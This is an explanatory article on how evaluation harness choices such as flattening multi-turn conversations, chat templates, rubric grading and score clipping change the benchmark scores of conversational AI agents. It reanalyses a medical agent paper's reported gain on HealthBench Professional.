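# How evaluation harness choices, such as flattening multi-turn conversations, change the benchmark scores of conversational AI agents

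## What happens between a benchmark's conversation and its score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems. For systems that talk with people, the items are usually conversations in which someone has asked a question, an assistant has answered, and the person has written again. The system under test has to produce the next reply. The evaluation harness is the software that loads the stored conversation, turns it into a prompt, sends it to the system, collects the reply, marks it and averages the marks into a single published score, such as 0.59. Two teams can run the same model on the same items and publish different scores because their harnesses differ at any of these steps, though readers tend to take the score as a property of the system.

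HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, makes the steps easy to follow. It has 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria for marking the replies, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the benchmark for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. A later benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 items that OpenAI selected from 15,079 conversations with clinicians.

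### From the stored conversation to the model's input

In *MDIA*, a paper on a medical agent of that name, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) explain that HealthBench Professional stores each item as a message list, an ordered list in which every entry, or turn, has a role and a text. In 115 of the 525 items, the user writes at least twice. In one example, a user asks what the FODMAP diet is (a diet for irritable bowel syndrome that cuts out certain poorly absorbed carbohydrates), the assistant explains, and the user then writes "now give me a table of permitted foods". The list ends there, with the roles user, assistant and user, and the system under test has to write the fourth turn.

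Besides the user and assistant roles, there is a system role for standing instructions, and agents that use tools add a role for the tools' output. The role affects how a model treats the text. According to *Create eval run*, the reference page for OpenAI's hosted evaluation service, instructions in a system or developer message take precedence over a user's, and an assistant message is treated as the model's own earlier output. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) places the same wrong sum, 5 × 16 = 96, under different roles to find out when models flag the error. Entries can carry other labels too. For GPT-5.3-Codex and later models, OpenAI tags assistant messages as interim commentary or final answer. It warns that performance can drop if a follow-up request omits the tag, which would happen with a harness that copies only role and text.

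The harness then passes the list of messages to the system, either intact (native multi-turn input) or flattened into a single prompt, with or without the earlier turns. It can also add a system message at the start. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models on a mental-health subset they took from HealthBench, giving each model the messages verbatim with no system message added.

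Even an intact list has to go through one more conversion, because a language model only ever continues a single sequence of tokens (the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary). A chat template turns the list into that sequence. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, explains, the template writes the messages out in order and puts control tokens around them. With the control tokens described in italics, the FODMAP item comes out roughly like this:

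> *start of user turn* · what is the FODMAP diet · *end of turn* · *start of assistant turn* · (the explanation) · *end of turn* · *start of user turn* · now give me a table of permitted foods · *end of turn* · *start of assistant turn*

The last marker, which Hugging Face calls the generation prompt, has no text after it. It signals that an assistant's reply comes next, and without it some models continue the user's message.

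Templates differ even between models built from the same base model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. The Mistral template puts a pair of markers around each user message and no opening marker before the assistant's, while the Zephyr template labels every speaker. Some templates also add text. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) prints the templates for the two models it compares. The Dream-7B template inserts a system message, "You are a helpful assistant", but the LLaDA-8B template does not add one.

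It is not always obvious who applies the template, or whether anyone does. In the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing program, the tester has to turn it on with a flag. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*, the same flag also removes the space the program normally puts before the answer. With a hosted model, the provider converts the conversation out of the tester's sight. OpenAI tells users of its open-weight gpt-oss models that they don't need to worry about the models' special message format unless they build their own software for running the model.

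Hugging Face warns that the wrong control tokens make chat models drastically worse, but applying a model's native template can also lower its accuracy. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions with and without the native template, keeping the content of the prompt fixed. All six were less accurate with the template, typically by a substantial amount. The sample is small and covers only mathematics, so it doesn't settle whether a tester should apply the template to a medical conversation.

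### Model, agent and two meanings of "harness"

A bare model takes in one sequence, writes one reply and stops. Many conversational products are agents, which combine a model with instructions, tools and a control loop. The loop calls the model, runs any tool the model requests, feeds the result back and repeats until some rule ends the episode. MDIA is built this way, as a graph of specialised steps on Google's Gemini models. One step gathers evidence with 14 medical tools, another picks a specialist branch, and later steps write and check the answer. The evaluation harness sends its conversation to the agent's endpoint and gets a finished reply back. In between, the agent writes several prompts of its own, any of which may drop or rearrange what the harness sent.

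*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats a single model call with no external actions as the limiting case of an agent, so the same description covers both. *MedicalHarness* (2026) formally defines an agent as a pair (m, h), where m is the model and h consists of three procedures. The first selects what the model sees, the second carries out its actions and updates the state, and the third decides when to stop. The run leaves a record of steps, τ, and the task's marking rule R gives that record a score Y = R(τ) between 0 and 1, so Y always measures the pair rather than m alone.

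*MedicalHarness* calls h a "harness", which is also the usual word for the testing software, and this causes a lot of confusion. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, traces the term from the tack of a draught horse through software testing and machine-learning evaluation to agents. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs the tests from end to end, from an agent harness, or scaffold, which enables the model to act. Hugging Face, in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), instead separates the scaffolding (instructions, tool descriptions, output format) from the harness that executes the loop, and acknowledges that many of these terms have no universally accepted definition. The least ambiguous names are probably "evaluation harness" for the testing software and "agent loop" for the code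 around the model.

The evaluation harness composes the input before the agent starts work, and a good part of its influence on the score comes from this step. De Macedo's account omits it, saying that the agent loop controls the work while it happens and the evaluation harness observes from outside afterwards.

### From the reply to the score

When a question has one right answer, a short program can mark the reply. The mathematics scorer in *DUET* (2026) finds the last boxed expression in the reply and compares it with the reference answer, so a correct result outside a box presumably gets no credit. Reasoning models may produce long working before the answer, and Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?* advises testers to remove it before they process the reply. Some multiple-choice tests compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option instead of marking a reply. Most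 models behind a commercial interface do not return those probabilities, so testers have to mark generated text.

Medical advice rarely has a single right answer, so HealthBench uses a rubric: a list of criteria, each with positive or negative points. A second language model grades the reply, with a separate call for each criterion. In each call it receives the conversation, the reply and the criterion, and returns true or false. According to Inspect Evals, a single conversation takes 10 to 20 such calls. Under the grader's instructions, which Flathers and colleagues reprint in full, a reply meets a criterion with several parts only if it satisfies all of them, but it need not include every example listed after "such as" or "including".

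The score of one item is then

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive points)

Negative criteria enter the numerator only. "Met" is bad news there, because the criterion describes a fault. Suppose the FODMAP item had the following rubric, an invention on the pattern of the sample that Inspect Evals prints, and the reply was a neat table with onion in the wrong column:

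| Criterion | Points | Met? | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer as a table | +5 | yes | 5 |
| Includes permitted staples such as rice and carrots | +7 | yes | 7 |
| Advises working with a dietitian | +4 | no | 0 |
| Lists onion, which the diet excludes, as permitted | −6 | yes | −6 |

The reply earns 5 + 7 − 6 = 6 of 16 positive points, or 0.375. Without the onion it would have earned 12, or 0.75. A reply that only recommended onions would score −6 ÷ 16 = −0.375, so an item's score can be negative.

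The benchmark score is the mean over all items, and only this mean is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If the FODMAP reply scores 0.375 and the only other item scores −0.125, the mean is 0.125. A harness that clipped each item before averaging would report 0.1875, about 6 percentage points more for the same two replies. Clipping also hides how far the mean falls below zero. On the 119 hardest items of HealthBench-Psych, GPT-3.5-turbo has a score of 0.000 with a confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.000, as would be expected if its mean were well below zero before clipping.

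HealthBench Professional corrects scores for reply length. *InclusionMed* (2026) applies this correction to each of a model's 4,200 grades (eight for each of the 525 items), averages the corrected grades, and then clips the average.

### Before the reply and after it

Everything the harness does before the system replies is an input-side choice. This includes which turns to pass on, which roles to give them, and which system message and template to use. These choices change what the system reads, so they change its replies even though its weights stay the same. Scoring-side choices are made after the reply and include answer extraction, the choice of grader, the length correction and the clipping. They change the score of replies that are already fixed.

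The grader's prompt may differ from the input to the system under test. HealthBench's grader receives the conversation. If the harness passes the system only the final message of the FODMAP item, the system has to guess which foods the user means and what would permit them. The grader still marks the table against a diet that appeared two turns earlier, so the lost points look like a gap in medical knowledge.

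Changing how replies are scored can raise or lower a benchmark score. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) lists scores for the same replies with and without the length correction. With the correction, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol drops from 62.36 to 59.08 on HealthBench Professional, where its answers averaged about 3,100 characters. It rises from 38.59 to 41.21 on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench items, where its answers averaged about 1,700 characters. The treatment of refusals also affects scores. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal on 10 of the 610 conversations in HealthBench-Psych. Flathers and colleagues graded those refusals as they stood, which gave a score of 0.620; leaving them out gives 0.631.

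"Same model", "same agent" and "same responses" are different claims. "Same model" means only that the weights are identical, so the instructions, tools, agent loop and input may all have changed. "Same agent" means that the instructions, tools and loop are identical too, but the agent may still have received a different version of the conversation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco make this claim when they change how their harness passes on conversations "with zero changes to the agent". Even with identical input, an agent that samples its words at random can respond differently on a second run. A difference in scores can be attributed to the scoring alone only if the responses are the same. Flathers and colleagues ensured this by storing one reply per model and conversation and having three graders mark the identical text. OpenAI's evaluation service also accepts stored completions as the data for a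 run.

A benchmark rerun can produce a different score for nominally the same model. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.505 for OpenAI's o3 on HealthBench, against 0.60 in the original paper. The rerun used new replies, 250 conversations instead of 5,000, and GPT-4o-mini as the grader instead of GPT-4.1. The standard error was 0.021, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but these figures don't show how much of it came from the grader. With the same substitute grader, GPT-4o scored exactly its published 0.32 on the full set, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 0.22 instead of 0.16. Flathers and colleagues followed the original procedure more closely. They generated fresh GPT-4.1 replies for all of HealthBench Hard, kept OpenAI's grader prompt and grading temperature, and got 0.157, against OpenAI's published 0.16.

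## How can a conversation be turned into a single prompt, and what does each way lose?

A harness determines how much of a multi-turn conversation the model receives, and in what form. The user's messages are u₁, …, uₖ, and the assistant's replies between them are a₁, …, aₖ₋₁. Each way of building the input is a function of the sequence (u₁, a₁, …, uₖ). In the FODMAP item, k is 2 and u₂ is the request for a table.

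A conversation turned into a single prompt can lose content when earlier text is dropped. It can lose structure when roles and turn boundaries become ordinary text. It can also lose authorship when the assistant's earlier replies reach the model as something the user pasted in.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco built four of the functions below into their harness: the last user message, role labels, XML-style tags and the native list. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested the other three on real chat logs in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* In the table, + joins pieces of text into one string, and square brackets enclose a message list.

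| Strategy | Function | Input for the FODMAP item | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last user message only | uₖ | The request for a table | Content: everything earlier |
| Plain role labels | "User:" + u₁ + "Assistant:" + a₁ + … + "User:" + uₖ | One message holding all three texts, each behind a label | Structure, authorship |
| XML-style tags | tag(user, u₁) + tag(assistant, a₁) + … + tag(user, uₖ) | One message holding all three texts, each between two tags | Structure, authorship |
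| Native message list | [user: u₁, assistant: a₁, …, user: uₖ] | Three messages with their roles | Nothing |
| User turns only | [user: u₁, assistant: p, …, user: uₖ], where p is a placeholder | The question, the placeholder, the request | Content: all replies |
| Last exchange only | [user: uₖ₋₁, assistant: aₖ₋₁, user: uₖ] | The same three messages as the native list | Content: everything before that exchange |
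| Summaries of replies | [user: u₁, assistant: s(a₁), …, user: uₖ], where s shortens a reply | The question, one sentence about the diet, the request | Content: detail in the replies |

We can work out the effect on a score with the item's invented rubric, which gives 5 points for a table, 7 for permitted staples and 4 for the dietitian, and deducts 6 for onion. Suppose the explanation a₁ also sorted foods into vegetables, fruit, grains and dairy, and a fifth criterion gives 4 points for keeping those groups. The positive points then add up to 20, and an agent given the native list can earn all of them.

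### Only the last message

Under last-user flattening, the sensible reply to the FODMAP item is to ask which diet the user means, but that reply meets none of the five criteria and scores 0. A system that guesses that the user means a diabetes diet, and puts brown rice, carrots and onions in an unsorted table, scores higher, with 5 + 7 − 6 = 6 of 20 points, or 0.30.

Real users often leave details from earlier messages out of their last one. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) searched the user messages in 8,133 conversations, 670 from a commercial collection and 7,463 from a public dataset called PRISM, for nine kinds of detail, such as a budget, a location, a correction or a request for evidence. In 50.3% of the commercial conversations and 44.8% of the PRISM ones, at least one kind appeared earlier and was missing from the final message. In an example he constructed, a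 laptop buyer asks for something light, then sets a limit of $900 and asks for good Linux support, and ends with "Not that one. Which is better?"

The final message omits earlier details more often in longer conversations. In conversations with two user messages, it lacked a kind of detail given earlier 36.5% of the time in the commercial set and 26.3% in PRISM. With five or more messages, this rose to 72.2% and 71.0%. Tannenbaum also reports that the final message contains only about 36% of the distinct content words the user has written, but any message of its length would contain roughly that share, so the missing details are better evidence. None of these figures measures how much worse the answers get.

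Some follow-ups lose nothing when they are sent without the earlier turns. In the chat logs that Huang and colleagues studied, a language model classified 36.4% of user turns as self-contained. When an item has only one user message, as 410 of the 525 in HealthBench Professional do, the last user message is the same input as the native message list. How much this method distorts a benchmark score therefore depends heavily on the mix of items.

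Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe last-user flattening as the default in simple-evals, OpenAI's reference evaluation code. Results from Flathers and colleagues are some indirect evidence against this, at least for the original HealthBench. They passed on every message and almost exactly reproduced OpenAI's score on HealthBench Hard. If OpenAI had dropped the earlier turns, the two scores would probably differ more.

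### All the text in one message

With role labels or XML-style tags, every word of the FODMAP conversation is still there, and all 20 points stay within reach. What changes is the token sequence. A labelled transcript is a single user message, so the chat template puts only one pair of markers around all of it:

> *start of user turn* · User: what is the FODMAP diet · Assistant: (the explanation) · User: now give me a table of permitted foods · *end of turn* · *start of assistant turn*

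The speaker labels are plain text, so the model has to work out from them where one turn stops and the next begins. That is easy in this example but harder if a clinician has pasted in a consultation transcript with its own speaker labels. XML-style tags help by also marking where each turn ends, but they are still text, and a pasted web page may contain similar tags.

A model given a transcript might continue the dialogue, summarise it or comment on it, so testers who flatten a conversation into a transcript tend to add instructions. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which tests two eight-billion-parameter models on HealthBench, puts the whole conversation under the heading "CONVERSATION", after a paragraph instructing the model to read everything, answer the user's final message and output only the response. Comparing this prompt with a native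 message list would measure the effect of that paragraph as well as the effect of flattening.

If the harness labels every item, even a single question that needs no flattening would start with "User:". This would change the input for every item of HealthBench Professional, not just those with follow-ups.

Published prompts sometimes don't specify how the conversation is formatted. *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation of clinical language models, gives its HealthBench prompt as the line "You are a helpful assistant" followed by a slot named "Multi-turn conversation". That slot could hold either a list of messages or a single string with labelled turns.

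Flattening also loses the authorship of the assistant's earlier replies, which is harder to notice than the missing markers. Huang and colleagues replaced those replies with unrelated filler text of the same length, and in one answer GPT-5.2 apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". It had written none of the filler, but treated it as its own because it appeared in the assistant role. Inside a user's message, the same filler would have looked like something the user had pasted by mistake.

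Suppose the stored explanation in the FODMAP item wrongly allows onion. With the native list, the system loses 6 points unless it contradicts what looks like its own advice. With a transcript, it only has to correct a document. That might be easier, in which case flattening would raise the score. But a system could also rely more on a document from the user than on its own earlier replies, so the direction of the effect isn't obvious in advance.

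Native input preserves the roles in the record, but it can also misstate who wrote a reply. Cruz and Rey-Blanco write that with the full list the agent resolves a follow-up "against its own prior reply", but in a stored conversation that reply comes from the dataset, and the system under test may never have produced anything like it.

Putting everything in one message has both raised and lowered measured performance. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports a gain of about 6–8% from using native messages in multi-turn tool use, while in *KnowMT-Bench* (2025), a test of factual question answering, one long prompt produced more factual answers.

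### Shortened histories

The last three strategies in the table lose only content, because they keep a list of messages with their roles, at least as Huang and colleagues implement them.

One way to keep only the user turns is to replace each assistant reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]", which preserves the alternation of user and assistant. A system message explains the placeholders and tells the model to focus on the most recent message. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the single word "Acknowledged" instead. In a control condition, the word is repeated until it is as long as the reply it replaces, to separate the effect of the missing content from that of a shorter input. A method called ERGO drops the replies and merges the user's messages into one prompt, which also removes the turn boundaries.

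In the FODMAP item, u₁ still mentions the diet, so the system can still earn 16 of the 20 points. It could earn the other 4 only if it happened to choose the same food groups as the missing explanation. Other conversations lose more. In one of the chat logs, a user asks for references and later writes "The second one is not working." The user's messages alone don't show which reference that was.

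Keeping only the last exchange makes no difference to the FODMAP item, which has only one earlier exchange, but it would matter in a longer conversation. If the user next asked for a week's shopping list based on the table, the system would receive the request for a table, the table and the new request, but not the question that named the diet. Unless the table's title mentioned FODMAP, the prompt would show which foods are allowed but not why, and the system might well add garlic, which is as unsuitable as onion.

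The result of summarizing depends on what the summary keeps. Huang and colleagues have the model under test summarize each reply in one sentence. For the FODMAP explanation, that might be "The assistant explained that the diet limits certain poorly absorbed carbohydrates to ease irritable bowel syndrome." This keeps the diet's purpose but omits the four food groups. A summary can also introduce a mistake, which the harness then passes on as part of the conversation.

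Removing content from a conversation can leave the reply just as good or even improve it. Huang and colleagues show a programming conversation in which the user asks for code using one method, UMAP, and later asks to use another, t-SNE. When the prompt included the model's earlier reply, the model carried a UMAP setting into the new code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when that reply was left out. Across their chat logs, the last exchange alone and the one-sentence summaries each matched or came close to the full history on response quality for three of four models, while deleting the whole history never did. *MT-OSC* (2026), which condenses the chat history during the conversation, likewise reports equal or better performance on most of its data with fewer tokens. But Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 choose the better of two replies, which is a much coarser test than a rubric.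 A reply could win such a comparison and still lose 4 points on HealthBench for ignoring the four food groups.

### Why harnesses flatten at all

Some tests need an interface that accepts only a string. According to LM Evaluation Harness' *Chat Templates*, multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the options work only with completion endpoints, which continue a text, and not with chat endpoints, which expect a list of messages. Turning a conversation into a single string need not lose anything if the string follows the format that the model learned in training. AISBench's *Meta Template*, a guide to another testing program, describes models trained on dialogues with "HUMAN" and "Bot" labels and end markers. Labelled text is the native format for such a model, but it is a poor substitute for the native format of a model trained on different markers.

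Older code is another likely reason. Many harnesses grew out of tests with one question per item, which need only a string. The basic generation request in the LM Evaluation Harness is still a context string paired with some settings, as its *lm base class* documents. Someone who adds a multi-turn benchmark to such a harness has to turn a list of messages into a string, and the shortest way is to take the last message. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* also seems to adapt a single-question prompt, but it keeps the conversation. The paper's other benchmark consists of single questions, which go under the heading "QUESTION", and its HealthBench prompt has the same layout with a conversation in place of the question.

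Search tools need a single query too. Searching a medical database for "table of permitted foods" would return little about FODMAPs, so something has to combine u₁ and u₂ into a query that makes sense alone. An agent can also condense the conversation itself, even when the harness passes it every message. MDIA's intake step receives the full message list but writes a dossier for the next step, and a step that reads only the dossier misses whatever the intake step left out.

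### Conversational question answering before chat models

Researchers faced the same choice before chat models existed. In conversational question answering, a system read a passage and answered a series of questions about it, many of which made no sense on their own. *BERT with History Answer Embedding for Conversational Question Answering* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a dialogue about the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet. The first question asks whether he was known for being intelligent. The answer is no, and the next question is "Why did people feel that way?"

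The simplest method was concatenation, which puts the earlier questions and answers in front of the current question. Qu and colleagues tried this with BERT, a language model from 2018, on a dataset called QuAC. The F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 54.4 without any history to 62.0. Adding only the earlier answers gave 61.8, so the earlier questions contributed very little. Scores were highest with one or two earlier turns and fell steeply with more. BERT's input in these experiments held 384 tokens, so a long history left less room for the passage that contained the answer.

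Question rewriting avoids the long input by having a separate model read the history and turn the current question into one that stands alone, such as "Why did people feel that Pinochet was not intelligent?" In the notation used above, the input is r(u₁, a₁, …, uₖ), where r is the rewriting model. This is also a flattening strategy, and the obvious one for a search tool. For the FODMAP item, it would give something like "Give me a table of foods permitted on the FODMAP diet". An answer to that prompt could earn up to 16 points, or all 20 if the rewritten question also mentions the food groups.

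*On the Robustness of Dialogue History Representation in Conversational Question Answering* (2022) compared these methods on QuAC with the same underlying model. Concatenation scored 65.8, rewriting 64.6 and the two together 67.3, which suggests that the rewritten questions left out useful information from the history. Marking the earlier answers inside the passage scored higher still, at 68.9, but this advantage was less reliable with little training data or passages from other fields.

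These systems had no assistant role to preserve, and people wrote the earlier answers in QuAC. The problem was mainly what to include and how much would fit. Who wrote each part mattered only once models had learned to treat some of their input as their own words.

### What current harnesses let testers choose

Newer programs make some of these decisions explicit. *UniDial-EvalKit* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an open-source harness for multi-turn tests, stores every turn with its role and text. A setting for each dialogue determines whether the system receives the stored replies or its own. Stored replies give every system the same input. If a system receives its own replies, the history is one it produced, but the user's next message may no longer fit. For example, "the second one" could now refer to something different, or to nothing. Only one of the seven included benchmarks feeds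 the system's own replies back. For agents that keep a memory, the harness also signals when a dialogue begins and ends, so that nothing carries over from one test item to the next.

OpenAI's evaluation service lets testers either reference a stored series of messages or fill a template with fields from each item. The template makes it easy to flatten a conversation accidentally. Inserting only the field with the final message produces last-user flattening, while inserting a field with the whole transcript produces full-content flattening.

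The LM Evaluation Harness has a setting that does the reverse, turning single questions into a conversation. Many tests are few-shot, meaning the prompt shows the model some worked examples before the real question. When a tester turns on the chat template, the harness by default presents each example as an exchange in which the user asks the question and the assistant gives the correct answer. The model then appears to have answered everything correctly so far, in a dialogue that never took place. Setting "fewshot_as_multiturn" to false turns this off while keeping the template. NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type*, which documents the company's own interface to the harness, lists the template and the few-shot format as separate fields. Its sample configuration has eight examples and sets both fields to true.

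## How far did flattening move scores on HealthBench Professional?

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 alongside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version of its chatbot for verified medical professionals in the United States. By Cruz and Rey-Blanco's count, 236 of the 525 tasks are consultations, 147 are medical research and 142 are writing or documentation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the tasks come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

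These are the scores OpenAI published, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| System | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | – |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians had unlimited time and could search the web. ChatGPT for Clinicians runs on GPT-5.4 and scores 10.9 points higher than GPT-5.4 alone, though The Decoder notes that it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the clinical setup. Six of the eight scores are between 43.7 and 48.1, so a harness setting that adds 6 points could move a system from the bottom of that range to above the top.

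### The reported gain

The claim that flattening moves scores by about 6 points comes from the May 2026 paper on MDIA, written by employees of TietAI, which develops the agent and the platform it runs on. Their harness originally sent MDIA only the last user message of each conversation. In 115 of the 525 tasks (22%), that message is a follow-up, and MDIA had to answer it without the earlier exchange. They fixed this with about 30 lines of Python and a change to a default setting, so that the harness passed the whole message list.

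Two models graded the runs: GPT-5.4, OpenAI's own choice of grader for this benchmark, and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the reasoning inside some versions of MDIA, so "the Gemini grader" below refers only to its use as a grader.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco consistently report a gain of 6.3 points under the GPT-5.4 grader, but under the Gemini grader they report 5.0 points in the introduction and 6.6 in the results section. The discrepancy is small, but its source affects which conclusions the experiment can support.

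### Which runs the figures come from

TietAI released MDIA in numbered versions and ran the full benchmark on most of them. Three of these versions matter here:

| Version | Reasoning model | Input | Gemini grader | GPT-5.4 grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0.36 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Last user message | 61.02 | 52.20 |
| v1.0.39 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last user message | 59.37 | 50.63 |
| v1.0.40 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Native message list | 65.98 | 58.50 |

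The paper's results section reports running v1.0.40 with and without flattening. Its last-user scores for that version are 59.4 under the Gemini grader and 52.2 under GPT-5.4, which exactly match the reported scores for v1.0.39 and v1.0.36, respectively. The paper's version history lists no last-user run of v1.0.40, and its summary of contributions gives the 6.3 points as the difference between v1.0.36 and v1.0.40. The "before" scores therefore almost certainly come from two earlier versions with different reasoning models, although a new run of v1.0.40 could have produced the same numbers by coincidence.

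Subtracting the scores in the table separates the two changes:

| Comparison | What changed | Gemini grader | GPT-5.4 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0.36 to v1.0.39 | Reasoning model | −1.65 | −1.57 |
| v1.0.39 to v1.0.40 | Flattening | +6.61 | +7.87 |
| v1.0.36 to v1.0.40 | Both | +4.96 | +6.30 |

The paper's reported gains of 5.0 and 6.3 points combine the benefit of the earlier turns with a slight loss from changing the reasoning model. With that model held fixed, the gain is 6.6 points under the Gemini grader and 7.9 under GPT-5.4. The reported figure for the paper's main grader therefore understates the benefit of the earlier turns.

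Even this comparison may not isolate the effect of the harness. A version number covers the whole agent, and MDIA searches the live web, so two runs can differ for other reasons. TietAI also fixed faults that had caused empty replies. The paper doesn't specify exactly when, but a note on the earliest version suggests that much of this work came before v1.0.36.

The gap persists across the rest of the version history, so it is unlikely to be the result of a lucky run. Under the Gemini grader, the four full runs with last-user flattening from v1.0.27 onwards scored between 58.5 and 61.0, and the four with native input scored between 65.9 and 67.7. Under GPT-5.4, the ranges were 49.5 to 52.2 and 57.8 to 62.7. Other things about the agent also changed, particularly in the later versions, but scores jumped when the harness changed and stayed above the flattened range afterwards.

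### The missing run

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also make a claim about how the two changes combine. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered the score when MDIA saw only the last message. With the full conversation, they say, the same replacement is a net benefit, because the newer model is much better at handling follow-up questions. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one change depends on the setting of the other. Estimating it takes four scores, and the paper has three. Under the Gemini grader they are:

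| Reasoning model | Last user message | Native message list |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.02 | No run |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.37 | 65.98 |

If x is the missing score, the interaction is the newer model's gain from the earlier turns minus the older model's:

(65.98 − 59.37) − (x − 61.02) = 67.63 − x

If x were 67.63, there would be no interaction. Both models would gain 6.61 points from the earlier turns, and the older one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would still be 1.65 points ahead. The newer model is the better choice with native input only if x is below 65.98, meaning that Gemini 2.5 Pro gains less than 4.96 points from seeing the whole conversation. That may well be so, but nobody tested it. Under the GPT-5.4 grader, the score without an interaction would be 60.07. In that case, MDIA would have overtaken ChatGPT for Clinicians in v1.0.40 if TietAI had kept the old model.

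The paper sensibly concludes that future tests of a new model should hold the flattening constant. Its evidence that the model swap eventually helped doesn't meet that standard. Version 1.0.40 scored higher than v1.0.36, which used the older model, but the flattening also changed between those two versions.

The two rows of the table may not differ in the way their labels suggest. According to the paper, every run up to v1.0.41 called only MDIA's intake step, but the model swap affected the later reasoning steps. Answers did become shorter after the swap (by 35% in cardiology), so the new model presumably had some influence. If it had none, v1.0.36 and v1.0.39 would be two runs of nearly the same agent, and the natural baseline would be their average. The gain from native input would then be 5.8 points under the Gemini grader and 7.1 under GPT-5.4.

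### About 30 points on 115 conversations

A gain of 6.6 points sounds moderate because most of the benchmark dilutes it. In 410 tasks there is only one user message, and MDIA receives exactly the same input under either setting. If those scores stay put, the other 115 tasks have to produce the whole gain:

6.61 × 525 ÷ 115 = 30.2 points

The same calculation for the GPT-5.4 grader gives 35.9 points. MDIA averaged about 66 over all tasks in v1.0.40 under the Gemini grader. If the tasks with follow-ups are about as hard as the others, withholding the earlier turns cut their average score from roughly 66 to 36.

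The estimated gain of about 30 points on the 115 flattened tasks assumes that scores on the 410 single-message tasks did not change between the two runs. Cruz and Rey-Blanco say those 410 scores were flat to within the standard error, but they don't print separate results for the two groups. The standard error for all 525 tasks was about 2.2 points, which implies about 2.5 points for the 410. A chance rise of 2.5 points in the single-message scores would lower the estimated gain to about 21 points, and an equal fall would raise it to about 39. Cruz and Rey-Blanco could narrow this range by averaging the 115 tasks separately.

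Some follow-ups also don't depend on earlier turns. If the share of self-contained turns were the same as in Huang and colleagues' chat logs (36.4%), the entire gain would have to come from only about 73 tasks, at an average of 47 points each. That average is large but not absurd, since the FODMAP item, scored with an invented rubric, lost between 70 and 100 points when the request for a table was sent without the earlier turns.

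The 6-point figure can't be carried over to another benchmark, because the effect on a headline score is the share of items with follow-ups multiplied by the average loss on those items. With an average loss of 30 points on those items, a benchmark in which half the conversations had follow-ups would lose 15 points, while one made up of single questions would lose nothing from flattening.

### The replies were not identical

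Cruz and Rey-Blanco write in their advice to other teams that the flattening strategy moves the score "on identical agent responses". This is wrong and contradicts their own explanation of the effect. On the tasks that matter, MDIA received different text under the two settings and gave different answers, and the graders scored the better-informed answers higher. Identical answers would have received the same scores, apart from grading noise, unless the harness had also changed what the grader reads, and the paper reports no such change.

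The slip matters in practice because anyone with the stored replies can cheaply measure the effect of a scoring setting by grading them again. Flattening changes the agent's input, so measuring its effect requires running the agent again on the other version to get new replies. For the same reason, regrading can't supply the missing score for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Did OpenAI's code drop the earlier turns?

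The evidence is against Cruz and Rey-Blanco's claim that simple-evals drops the earlier turns by default, so that HealthBench Professional results may understate the performance of any agent that can use a whole conversation. The claim gave their result wider significance because, if it were true, many published scores could contain a large error.

The repository does not support the claim. The front page of OpenAI's *simple evals* lists the original HealthBench among its evaluations but not HealthBench Professional. OpenAI stopped updating the collection for new models and results in July 2025, nine months before the newer benchmark came out, and said it was not accepting new evaluations. Any "simple-evals default" for HealthBench Professional would therefore have to be the original benchmark's procedure, carried over by whoever wrote the new harness. The front page does not specify which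 turns that procedure passes on.

Inspect Evals, which has a version of the benchmark for the UK AI Security Institute's framework, documents settings for the subset of items, the grader and the statistics, but none for flattening. It also doesn't state what input the model under test receives.

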